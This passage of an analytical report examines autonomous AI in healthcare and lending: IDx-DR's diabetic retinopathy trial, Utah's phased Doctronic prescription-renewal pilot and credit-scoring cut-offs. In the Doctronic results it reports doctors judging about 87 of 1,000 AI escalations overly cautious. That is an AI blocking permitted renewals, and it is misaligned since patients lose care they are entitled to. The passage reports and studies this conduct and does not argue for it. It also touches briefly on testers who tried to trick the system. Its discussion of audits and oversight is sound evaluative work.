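| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Patients with usable images | None stated | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

A developer can find more disease by lowering the score that counts as positive, but the software will then also refer more healthy people. If IDx had chosen that score after seeing the results, the software would have looked better in the trial than in later use, and staff who can't read retinal photographs would have had no way to notice.

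The sensitivity goal is weaker than it sounds, because the trial formally tested only whether sensitivity was above 75% (and specificity above 77.5%). The results rule out a system that finds only three-quarters of cases, but they are consistent with a true sensitivity of 82%. The software did better on dangerous disease, finding 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening retinopathy or swelling, and 47 of 51 when macular scans were also counted.

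IDx-DR's output goes to the patient unchanged, so the diagnosis patients receive is as accurate as the system is on its own, as long as clinics use it as the trial did.

### What the results mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose that 1,000 patients have usable images and 10% of them have more than mild retinopathy. At the trial's accuracy, the results would be:

| | Positive: refer | Negative: test again in a year | Total |
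|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Mild or none | 84 | 816 | 900 |
| Total | 171 | 829 | 1,000 |

If 10% of the patients tested had the disease, about half of those referred would have it, and a patient with a negative result would still have a 1.6% chance of having it. In the trial, 73% of referred patients had the disease. The figure was higher because about 24% of participants had the disease, partly because the researchers sought out people with poorly controlled diabetes.

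A clinic could pay a specialist to check the negative results. A specialist who caught half of the 13 misses would find one missed patient for roughly every 125 sets of photographs. This might be worth the money where specialists are easy to hire, but the system is meant for places where they aren't.

Eye doctors miss cases too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. Even at 73%, doctors would find only about 37 of the 100 patients with disease if half of these 1,000 patients went for an examination. This is the best argument for letting the software decide alone, although it assumes that patients referred by the software will go on to see a doctor.

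### Patients who get no result

In the trial, the operator had up to three attempts to get photographs that the software accepted. If none were accepted, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and had up to three more attempts. Of the patients who got a result, 65% needed only the first set of photographs and 24% needed the drops. At the end, 33 of 852 patients still had no result, and ten of those 33 had the disease.

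The published sensitivity excludes patients who get no result. If clinics sent them home, 173 of the 208 diseased patients would be referred, or 83%. Referring them all would raise that to 183, or 88%. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, tells clinics to retest such patients immediately or refer them. In a group of 1,000 with 10% prevalence, about 39 would get no result, and referring them would raise referrals from 164 to about 203.

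The share of patients who get no result can be far higher. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, without using eye drops or retaking rejected photographs, and 63.4% got a result. This is close to the share who succeeded at the first attempt in the American trial, which suggests that drops and retakes explain most of that trial's higher final rate.

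The German patients without a result were also at higher risk. They were in their early sixties on average, compared with 46 for those with a result, and many had cataracts or small pupils. Staff failed to get a full set of images from 10.5% of all patients but from 37% of those with severe retinopathy in the left eye. A clinic that treated a missing result as a sign of healthy eyes would overlook many of the people who most needed a doctor.

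Training affects the failure rate as well. In the German study, the software rejected 47% of one medical student's photographs on the first day and none on the fourth, then 19% after a break of more than six months. The student examined only 86 patients, but the pattern is good reason to include staff training in the safety case. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review of several systems, found rejection rates from 3% to 24%. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports that only 13 of 202 patients got no result at a Canadian clinic using EyeArt, a rival product. The clinic referred all 13, along with the 42 who tested positive.

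### What limited the risk

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for use with one model of camera, in adults with diagnosed diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial had also excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or lasting loss of sight. This narrow intended use is a safety measure, since it limits the software to the kind of patient researchers tested it on and leaves unusual cases to doctors. However, the software analyses only the photographs, so staff have to ask about symptoms and earlier eye disease before they use it.

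The output also limits the harm from an error. A positive result leads to an examination that the patient should have had anyway, and an eye doctor will confirm the disease before treating it. A missed case is more serious, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly and the patient should return in a year.

Repeating the test immediately would help much less. In a separate study, staff took ten sets of photographs of each of 24 patients, and for 23 of them the software gave the same answer every time. A second test next week would therefore probably repeat the first one's mistake. A test next year has a better chance of catching the disease because it will have become easier to see.

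IDx-DR does not learn from the patients it tests. The company had to write a protocol stating which changes to the algorithm could affect safety or effectiveness and so need a new FDA submission. The FDA cleared a later version separately in 2022, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. The FDA also set rules for every later device of this type, including accuracy tests under realistic conditions, a training programme and evidence that the training works. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* lists three cleared systems: LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

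#### Who pays for a wrong result

In its contracts, the manufacturer of IDx-DR voluntarily accepts liability for the device's performance. This suits the way clinics use the test, because a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't check the result. If that doctor were liable for it, the clinic would have a strong reason to pay a specialist to read every image, which would make the system advisory again.

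Accepting liability also gives the company a financial reason to keep the intended use narrow and to watch for errors. Makers of advisory products have less reason to do so. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, an article by Hardian Health, a consultancy for makers of medical AI, argues that many of these makers use the clinician as a "crutch" to move risk from the product to its user.

The company can keep this promise only as far as its money and insurance allow, and a patient who loses sight years later may struggle to prove that the disease was visible on the day of the test. The promise covers the device's performance but not a clinic's failure to send a referral. General liability law would have to settle what the contract leaves out.

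### What an eye doctor would also have done

An eye doctor looking for retinopathy may notice other diseases. In the trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The software gave a negative result to six of them and to 13 of the 26 participants with signs of possible macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues reply that only about two of the six would have had glaucoma, and that much less evidence supports screening for these diseases than for retinopathy. The product's warnings state that it doesn't detect either disease.

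A patient may still hear "negative" and assume that their eyes are healthy. In assessing the risks, the FDA assumed that patients would keep seeing an eye doctor, who would look for other diseases and catch some of the retinopathy that the software had missed. But clinics buy the system because so many patients don't see an eye doctor, so this safeguard is weakest for the people with the most to gain from the test.

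*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* adds the criticism that removing the clinician also removes a continual source of feedback. When a specialist reads every image, a rise in disagreements with the AI can reveal that something has gone wrong. With an autonomous test, eye doctors can still report false alarms, but no one examines most of the patients with negative results.

A sample audit could fill much of this gap, and it would work better here than in breast screening, where misses among the scans that AI might clear are extremely rare. In the example above, specialists who examined 1,000 patients with negative results would expect to find about 16 with the disease. If the software's miss rate doubled, they would expect to find about 31, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The specialists would need to examine the patients' eyes or take wider photographs, because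 the original photographs don't show all of the disease.

### Accuracy since the trial

The reference standard has a large effect on measured sensitivity. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review, describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR found 91% of cases under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. Specificity was about the same, at 84% and 86%. When a clinic compares two products by their published sensitivities, the difference may come from how the studies defined the disease.

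In the German hospital, the software sorted patients into four grades from none to severe. It gave a higher grade than the examining ophthalmologist did to 41.0% of patients with a result, and a lower grade to 4.8%. Some of the higher grades may have been correct, since ophthalmologists sometimes miss disease. But when ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, the software's grade was still higher in 43.6% of cases, so it probably does overstate severity.

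Hunfeld and colleagues conclude that physicians should continue to supervise the system, especially its positive results. Checking those results would reduce unnecessary referrals, but it wouldn't help the patients the system misses, and patients might have to wait for their results. The researchers also accept that overestimating disease is the safer mistake for a screening test. The system gave only two patients with severe disease too low a grade.

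Eyes On Eyecare (2025) reports a meta-analysis of 17 studies in which another system, EyeArt, had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81%. In the example of 1,000 patients, EyeArt would miss five people with disease instead of 13 but refer 171 healthy people instead of 84. Whether that is better depends mainly on how many free appointments local eye doctors have.

### Whether more patients get care

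Few American patients have had an autonomous eye test. Insurers have had a billing code for it since January 2021, but according to Eyes On Eyecare, clinics billed it in 3,440 of 154,136 cases of diabetic eye imaging, or about 2%. Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI based detection of diabetic retinopathy* reports that fewer than 5% of the patients with diabetes in the study had eye imaging of any kind. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. Billing could still be this low if many of those clinics rarely use the system or don't bill for it separately.

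Patients take the test when clinics do offer it. The ACCESS trial randomly assigned young people with diabetes to an AI test during a clinic visit or to the usual advice to see an eye doctor. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* gives a completion rate of 100% with the AI, and *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* gives 22% for usual care. Most of this gain probably comes from putting a camera in the clinic, which would also work with a remote human reader, but the AI gives a result before the patient leaves.

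An immediate result seems to make patients more likely to attend the follow-up appointment. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* cites a study in which 51.5% of referred patients attended after an immediate AI result, compared with 39.6% after delayed human grading. In a London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine trial of 2,378 people in Tanzania, 35.9% of those who needed a specialist saw one within eight weeks of AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening (*AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*, 2026).

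These are large improvements, but attendance is still low. At the Tanzanian rate, only 31 of the 87 people the software found in the example would see a specialist within eight weeks. The other 56 far outnumber the 13 people it missed. A clinic with a fixed budget might protect more people's sight by paying someone to book appointments and arrange transport than by paying someone to check the AI's results.

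The evidence on fairness is less clear. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) describes a study of 3,745 patients who came to its eye institute for a retinopathy evaluation. African Americans made up 64.9% of those referred by the AI test and 44.4% of those referred by a doctor. The test may have brought in people who would otherwise have stayed away. However, the study used existing records, and the clinics with the AI may have had more African American patients to begin with. Abràmoff also contributed to this study.

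### Skin lesions and normal chest X-rays in Europe

European law sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. IDx-DR is in class IIa. Oxipit's class IIb product reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from the radiologists' worklist. People regularly audit a sample of its reports. Skin Analytics makes software that assesses skin lesions, and claims that clinicians can rely on its output without reviewing it. Hardian Health, which has Oxipit as a client, presents both products as examples for other developers but gives no trial results or error rates for either.

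Both claims are harder to support than the claim for IDx-DR. The eye test checks for one disease, while a report that a chest X-ray is normal rules out everything a radiologist might have found, from pneumonia to a small tumour. Developers would need to test the software on enough examples of each serious condition, including rare ones. Doctors also order many chest X-rays because a patient is already ill, so a wrong "normal" can delay treatment the patient needs that week.

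The question is narrower for skin lesions, but a missed melanoma can spread within months. People with diabetes should have another eye test in a year whatever the result. A patient told that a mole is harmless has no such appointment, so the developer would need to show a lower miss rate than IDx-DR's 13%, or the clinic would need to arrange a second look.

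## Utah's prescription renewals: removing the doctor in stages

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system renews patients' prescriptions, a task the law reserves for doctors and other licensed professionals. The system belongs to Doctronic, a New York company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. The FDA authorised the autonomous eye test after a completed trial, whereas Utah plans to remove the doctor in three phases while patients are already using the system, and to use the results of each phase to decide on the next. Seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal.

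### What the system may renew

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's system renew a licensed professional's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system can't start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and vitamins. The state later removed two of them, flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (a sedative used in some headache pills). The list excludes controlled substances and, according to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

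A request goes through five steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The system checks Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, for a more recent prescription.
4. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests.
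5. The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a doctor.

The system must escalate if Surescripts shows a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician, in person or by video.

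The first three steps rely on documents and records, but the fourth depends mostly on what the patient knows and remembers. A patient whose kidneys have deteriorated without symptoms can't report it.

### How the state set its rules aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of AI Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to temporarily suspend particular rules for one company, to find out whether the rules need changing. The regulator responsible for the rules has to agree. For Doctronic, this was the Division of Professional Licensing, which promised not to act against the company for practising without a licence as long as it kept to the agreement. The initial term was 12 months, ending in October 2026, and extending it requires a new decision. Either the office or the company can end the arrangement at any time. The agreement doesn't waive federal law, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't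 tell the Associated Press whether they had sought permission from the FDA.

A doctor's name still appears on every prescription. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this doctor as "an accountable practitioner behind every order". In the agreement, however, the licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, if the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. It would be unfair to punish doctors for decisions they never saw, but once they stop reviewing each case, the name on the prescription will mean less than a patient or pharmacist would expect.

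Patients keep the right to sue, but the office found that Doctronic's terms of service included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In its memorandum, the office proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. The maker of the autonomous eye test, by contrast, offered to accept liability in its contracts. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, called the Doctronic contract murky on who is responsible for injuries.

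### The three phases

The agreement sets out the phases as follows:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The system is advisory in phase one and semi-autonomous in phases two and three. Under the agreement, doctors review every phase-two renewal, though some accounts, including Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, say they review only a 10% sample. Full review would find errors that a sample would usually miss.

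Accounts of the first 250 reviews also differ because the state changed the rule. Originally, the whole system could move to phase two after 250 cases in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals before the last class leaves phase one.

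Moving to phase two also needs the office's approval. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The state has been stricter with newer pilots in which AI starts a treatment. In those, two doctors review each prescription at first. The company can apply to advance only after at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, and only if the AI stopped every time a safety rule required it.

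Doctronic had little direct evidence before the launch. Its scientists had compared the AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations and found that the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of them, but the study didn't test renewals. The company could have begun with a shadow deployment, in which doctors don't see the AI's output. Phase one produces similar data, but doctors see the AI's recommendation before making their own decision, which may make them more likely to agree with it.

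### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare gives them as percentages and describes the sample as small. For every 1,000 requests, they come to:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 43 |
| Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| **AI escalated the case** | **280** |
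| Doctor thought this appropriate | 193 |
| Doctor thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with 91% of the recommendations, and at least one doctor agreed with 97%. The AI's choice of which cases to escalate was useful, because a system that approved every request would have matched the first doctor in only 74% of cases (742 of 1,000), assuming "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed.

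The 97% agreement rate is less informative than it looks because the second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had hesitated. A second opinion could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 approvals, they might have objected to some. The two doctors disagreed in about two-thirds of the cases that both saw.

In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This could mean that the AI is as good as a doctor at this task, or that the chatbot's notes leave so much uncertain that doctors reach different conclusions from them. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* somewhat supports the second explanation, since the doctors who didn't approve a recommendation wanted more information,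 such as laboratory results.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer and the AI didn't ask the right question, both the AI and the doctor would probably approve the drug, and the case would count as an agreement. The American College of Physicians (ACP) also argued, in a letter to the board's chair, that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

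The evidence on harm is reassuring but limited. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The May figures came from Doctronic's own doctors. The state has begun an independent review of the company's reported data, but it released those figures without any findings from the review.

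Doctronic may also change the system before it advances. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that doctors thought it had escalated unnecessarily. If it approved all 87 of those cases, it would renew about 81% of requests instead of 72%. Patients would wait less, but the earlier reviews would no longer describe the system in use. Doctronic should repeat the phase-one reviews after any such change.

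### What 250 cases without a serious error would prove

Suppose phase one ends with 250 reviewed renewals and no serious errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 250 cases, the bound is 1.2%. A system with that error rate would make 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals, but would still have a one in 20 chance of completing phase one without any.

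| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two under the original rule) | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row shows why the change to separate groups mattered. If 3% of requests were for blood thinners, the original 250 cases would have included only seven or eight of them. (The table uses the exact formula here because 3/n is too rough for so few cases.) The system could have moved to phase two mainly on its record with statins and blood-pressure tablets, and then started renewing blood thinners without prior review. Under the new rule, 250 clean blood-thinner cases would lower the bound for that group to 1.2% as well.

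The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, 250 cases without a recorded error are consistent with a true rate of serious errors of up to 2.4%. The dermatologists in the study of language-model advice caught about a third of the AI's wrong answers, and at that catch rate the upper limit would be about 3.5%. Doctors who review renewals may do better, since the task is more routine, but nobody has measured their catch rate. Doctronic could measure it by mixing invented cases with known errors into the renewals that doctors review.

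Phase two is statistically the strongest part of the plan, because doctors review 1,000 patients' renewals that the system issued without prior approval. A patient might take the wrong drug for a few days before the review. That risk is tolerable for most drugs on the list, but a blood thinner can cause a dangerous bleed within that time.

### What the later sample would miss

In phase three, doctors would review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month. Suppose the system renews 10,000 prescriptions and ten of the renewals contain serious errors. A 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing each error, so it has about a 35% chance of missing all ten (0.9¹⁰). For a 5% sample, the chance is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). There would have to be 29 errors for a 10% sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

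Doctors could find more errors with the same amount of work if they didn't choose cases purely at random. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 renewals are for blood thinners, and these contain five of the ten errors. If doctors reviewed all 500, and another 500 chosen at random from the rest, their review would include all five of those errors. A random sample of 1,000 would include one error on average. Doctors would still need to review some renewals at random, because serious errors may turn up in renewals of drugs that everyone considered safe.

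Reports of harm could reveal what the sample misses, but the pilot is poorly set up to collect them. Doctronic only has to tell the state about bad outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who has a bleed will go to a hospital, where staff may not know that an AI renewed the drug. The system also doesn't alert the doctor who first prescribed it. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell that doctor, although it does send the renewal to Surescripts. Notifying the original prescriber automatically would cost little and would give a doctor who knows the patient a chance to object.

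### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the program immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgement about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. In an Associated Press report, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith, who was speaking for himself, said he often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months.

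The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory and invited it to examine the data and comment on future proposals.

The state had good reason not to stop the pilot in April, because patients in phase one were still getting a doctor's decision. But that doesn't address the board's main objection, which applies to the later phases, when a doctor doesn't review the renewal. The state has since acted on some of the board's concerns by setting up a joint working group with the board, removing flecainide from the pilot, and proposing stricter conditions for the drugs that doctors had singled out.

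Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI in medicine, attributes the resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have a financial interest in keeping this work, but the board's supporters also named specific drugs and dangers, and the state's clinical experts agreed with several of these concerns.

### Whether the AI needs the full health record

Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed. A patient's full electronic health record may also contain kidney and liver tests, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital notes, which can change the renewal decision. Metformin, a common diabetes drug, can be unsafe for a patient with poor kidney function, and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder can affect whether a patient should stay on an antidepressant. A hospital doctor may have told the patient to stop taking a drug that still looks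 current in Surescripts.

In its memorandum of May 2026, the Office of AI Policy considered three options:

- **Require the record.** The AI could renew a drug only after retrieving the patient's record, or if the patient agreed to a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician.
- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would recommend one or the other, and would ask patients who declined both to give a reason.
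- **Change nothing.**

The office recommended encouragement rather than a strict requirement. It reasoned that a requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also argued that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's ideal. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on their own records, without the prescriber's approval.

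The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, and the board's letter doesn't address it. However, the office admits that there is little data on how carefully clinicians review renewals. The agreement also sets up no comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way, so the pilot can't show whether the AI makes more or fewer mistakes than a busy clinic. An emergency refill is also a stopgap, while Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days and then renew it again. The office acknowledges that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

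Two of the office's reasons for the softer option are weak. It relied partly on doctors reviewing every renewal, but those reviews will stop. It also argued that the list leaves out the drugs for which records matter most, yet the same memorandum proposes laboratory tests for several drugs still on the list. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. They would also need current laboratory results on file, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

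The office was in effect proposing a strict requirement for these drugs and encouragement for the rest. That is sensible, because a missing laboratory result matters much less for an allergy tablet than for a blood thinner.

### The case for faster renewals

Patients who run out of a drug can also be harmed. The office cites an estimate that not taking prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and with $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. An AI could renew a prescription in minutes, at night and in several languages.

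These national figures greatly overstate what a renewal service could achieve. People also stop taking drugs because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to "friction" in getting a prescription, and that share includes patients who can't afford the medicine. The people who use Doctronic may also be organised enough to have renewed their prescriptions anyway. The state said on its status page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

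The benefit needed to justify the risk may still be modest. Suppose the system makes ten serious errors in 10,000 renewals. If 5% of the patients would otherwise have run out of their medicine, and 2% of those would have come to serious harm, the service would also prevent ten cases of serious harm. Utah could estimate how many patients would have run out, without waiting for phase three, by comparing pharmacy records for Doctronic's patients with those for similar patients elsewhere.

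### Should a state license AI to practise medicine?

The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes removing the doctor. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk, and that medicine depends on "judgment, context, and accountability". In support of its proposal, Doctronic cites 2024 guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which calls for doctors, regulators and companies to work together on AI. But Doctronic itself summarizes the guidance as supporting AI as a tool to enhance care, which is much weaker than endorsing a system that prescribes by itself.

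Utah insists that its agreements don't license AI companies to practise medicine. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the state has in effect given the system a medical licence. He doesn't object to AI prescribing in principle, but wants it to meet standards as demanding as those for doctors. He also argues that Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills that would license AI medical services openly.

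A licence for software would need different rules from a doctor's. A medical board can assume that a doctor it licenses will be the same person next year, but a company can change its AI overnight, and a flaw in the new version may affect every patient at once. One licensing model in the state's slides takes account of this. It replaces medical school with an FDA evaluation, followed by a "digital residency" under state monitoring and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. The Doctronic pilot resembles the residency without the earlier evaluation.

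Mello considers most of the drugs in the pilot low-risk, but in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* she warns that approval of one use quickly leads to others. Utah has since authorised Legion Health to renew psychiatric drugs, and in October 2026 it approved three more pilots. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) describes one of these, by Nolla Health, as the first in which AI can write a new prescription, for acne. The state limited Nolla to creams and other skin treatments, and a severe adverse event would automatically bring back full review by doctors. These safeguards are better than those in Doctronic's original agreement, but the state approved Nolla's pilot before Doctronic had shown that it could work safely without a doctor.

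On 24 November 2026 the Office of AI Policy published a draft law for the legislature's 2027 session. The draft would sort clinical AI into three classes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts first, under an approved protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review", which the draft defines as a provider evaluating the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches the patient.

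Doctronic's three phases correspond roughly to these classes. In phase three, doctors would never see 90–95% of the renewals and would check the rest only after the prescription had gone out. A monthly sample would therefore not count as meaningful review under the draft's definition, even for the patients in the sample.

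## Consumer credit: when a score becomes the decision

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to repay a loan. Lenders first used scores to advise loan officers, but many now let software approve or refuse applications that no employee has read. Lenders removed the loan officer gradually over decades, without needing a regulator to approve each step, whereas Utah is removing doctors from prescription renewals in stages set out in writing.

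### From advice to automatic decisions

Fair Isaac, an American analytics company, introduced the general-purpose credit score now called FICO in 1989. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of US mortgages, released advisory software that assesses mortgage applications, but the lender still decides whether to make the loan.

Automation went further in car loans. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, describes how a US dealer sends a customer's application electronically to several lenders. Each lender usually gets a credit report from one of three national bureaus, calculates its own score, and sorts the applicant into a risk tier that helps set the price. Some lenders leave most decisions to software, while others rely mainly on underwriters, the employees who decide whether to accept a risk. The Bank of England's surveys found that full automation is still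 rare in finance as a whole.

Scores also help lenders set the terms of a loan. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) studies a large car-finance company that adopted automated scoring, and estimates that the company's profits rose by about $1,000 per loan. The company gained about as much from offering more generous loans to low-risk borrowers as from screening out high-risk ones.

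Lending was easier to automate than medicine. A large lender receives many applications with the same fields, and within a few years it knows which borrowers repaid. It can also calculate how much money it loses on a default, while there is no agreed monetary value for the harm of a missed melanoma. No licensing law requires a professional to approve a car loan. A lender that automates badly loses money on the bad loans, which gives it a strong reason to check the software. It has less reason to worry about wrongful refusals, because it loses only a small profit when it turns away a good borrower, even though the applicant may be left without a car they need to get to work.

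### Setting the cut-off

Let p be the chance that an applicant defaults, m the profit on a repaid loan and L the loss on a default. The expected profit from approving the loan is:

(1 − p)m − pL

Refusing earns nothing, so the lender should approve when the expected profit is positive, or when the probability of default p is below m/(m + L). If a repaid loan earns $400 (m) and a default costs $6,000 (L), the cut-off is 400/6,400, or 6.25%. On average, the lender would make $208 on an applicant with a 3% risk of default and lose $240 on one with a 10% risk.

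Most of the people a lender refuses would have repaid. Of 100 applicants with a 10% risk of default, 90 would repay and earn the lender $36,000, but the other ten would cost it $60,000, so the lender is right to refuse all 100. A lender therefore can't label a single refusal right or wrong, as a researcher can with a diagnosis, and has to judge its model on groups of applicants.

If the lender charged enough to earn $600 on each repaid loan, it could raise the cut-off to a 9.1% risk of default, provided the higher payments didn't cause more defaults. Counting the borrower's interests would also change the cut-off. If a repaid loan were worth $300 to the borrower as well as $400 to the lender, the cut-off would be 10.4%, before allowing for the harm a default does to the borrower.

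#### When an underwriter is worth the cost

Lenders can send applications near the cut-off to an underwriter, who might phone an employer or ask for payslips. Suppose the model gives every applicant in a group a risk of 6.25%, but half really have a risk of 3.25% and the other half 9.25%. The lender would earn an average of $192 on each loan to the safer half and lose the same amount on each loan to the riskier half, so it would earn nothing by approving or refusing the whole group. A perfect underwriter would approve only the safer half and earn the lender an average of $96 per application.

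For a group that the model puts at 3%, the same review is worthless, because even the riskier half, at 6%, are below the cut-off. The width of the band worth reviewing depends on how well the underwriter can tell the two halves apart. If a review costs $40:

| Applicants the underwriter sorts correctly | Gain per review at the cut-off, before the cost | Range of predicted risk in which review pays |
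|---|---|---|
| 100% | $96 | 4.5–8.0% |
| 90% | $77 | 5.1–7.4% |
| 80% | $58 | 5.7–6.8% |
| 70% | $38 | None |

An underwriter who is right 70% of the time does much better than chance but never earns back the $40. If a larger loan made both the profit and the loss ten times as large, the cut-off would stay at 6.25%, but each review would gain ten times as much, and even the 70% underwriter would be worth paying. This helps explain why a person usually looks at a mortgage application but often doesn't look at a request for a small credit limit.

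### Whether software lends better than underwriters

The best evidence on defaults comes from a randomised experiment with 140,000 car-loan applications. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than those underwritten by people. Part of the extra profit came from the higher interest rates on the algorithm's loans.

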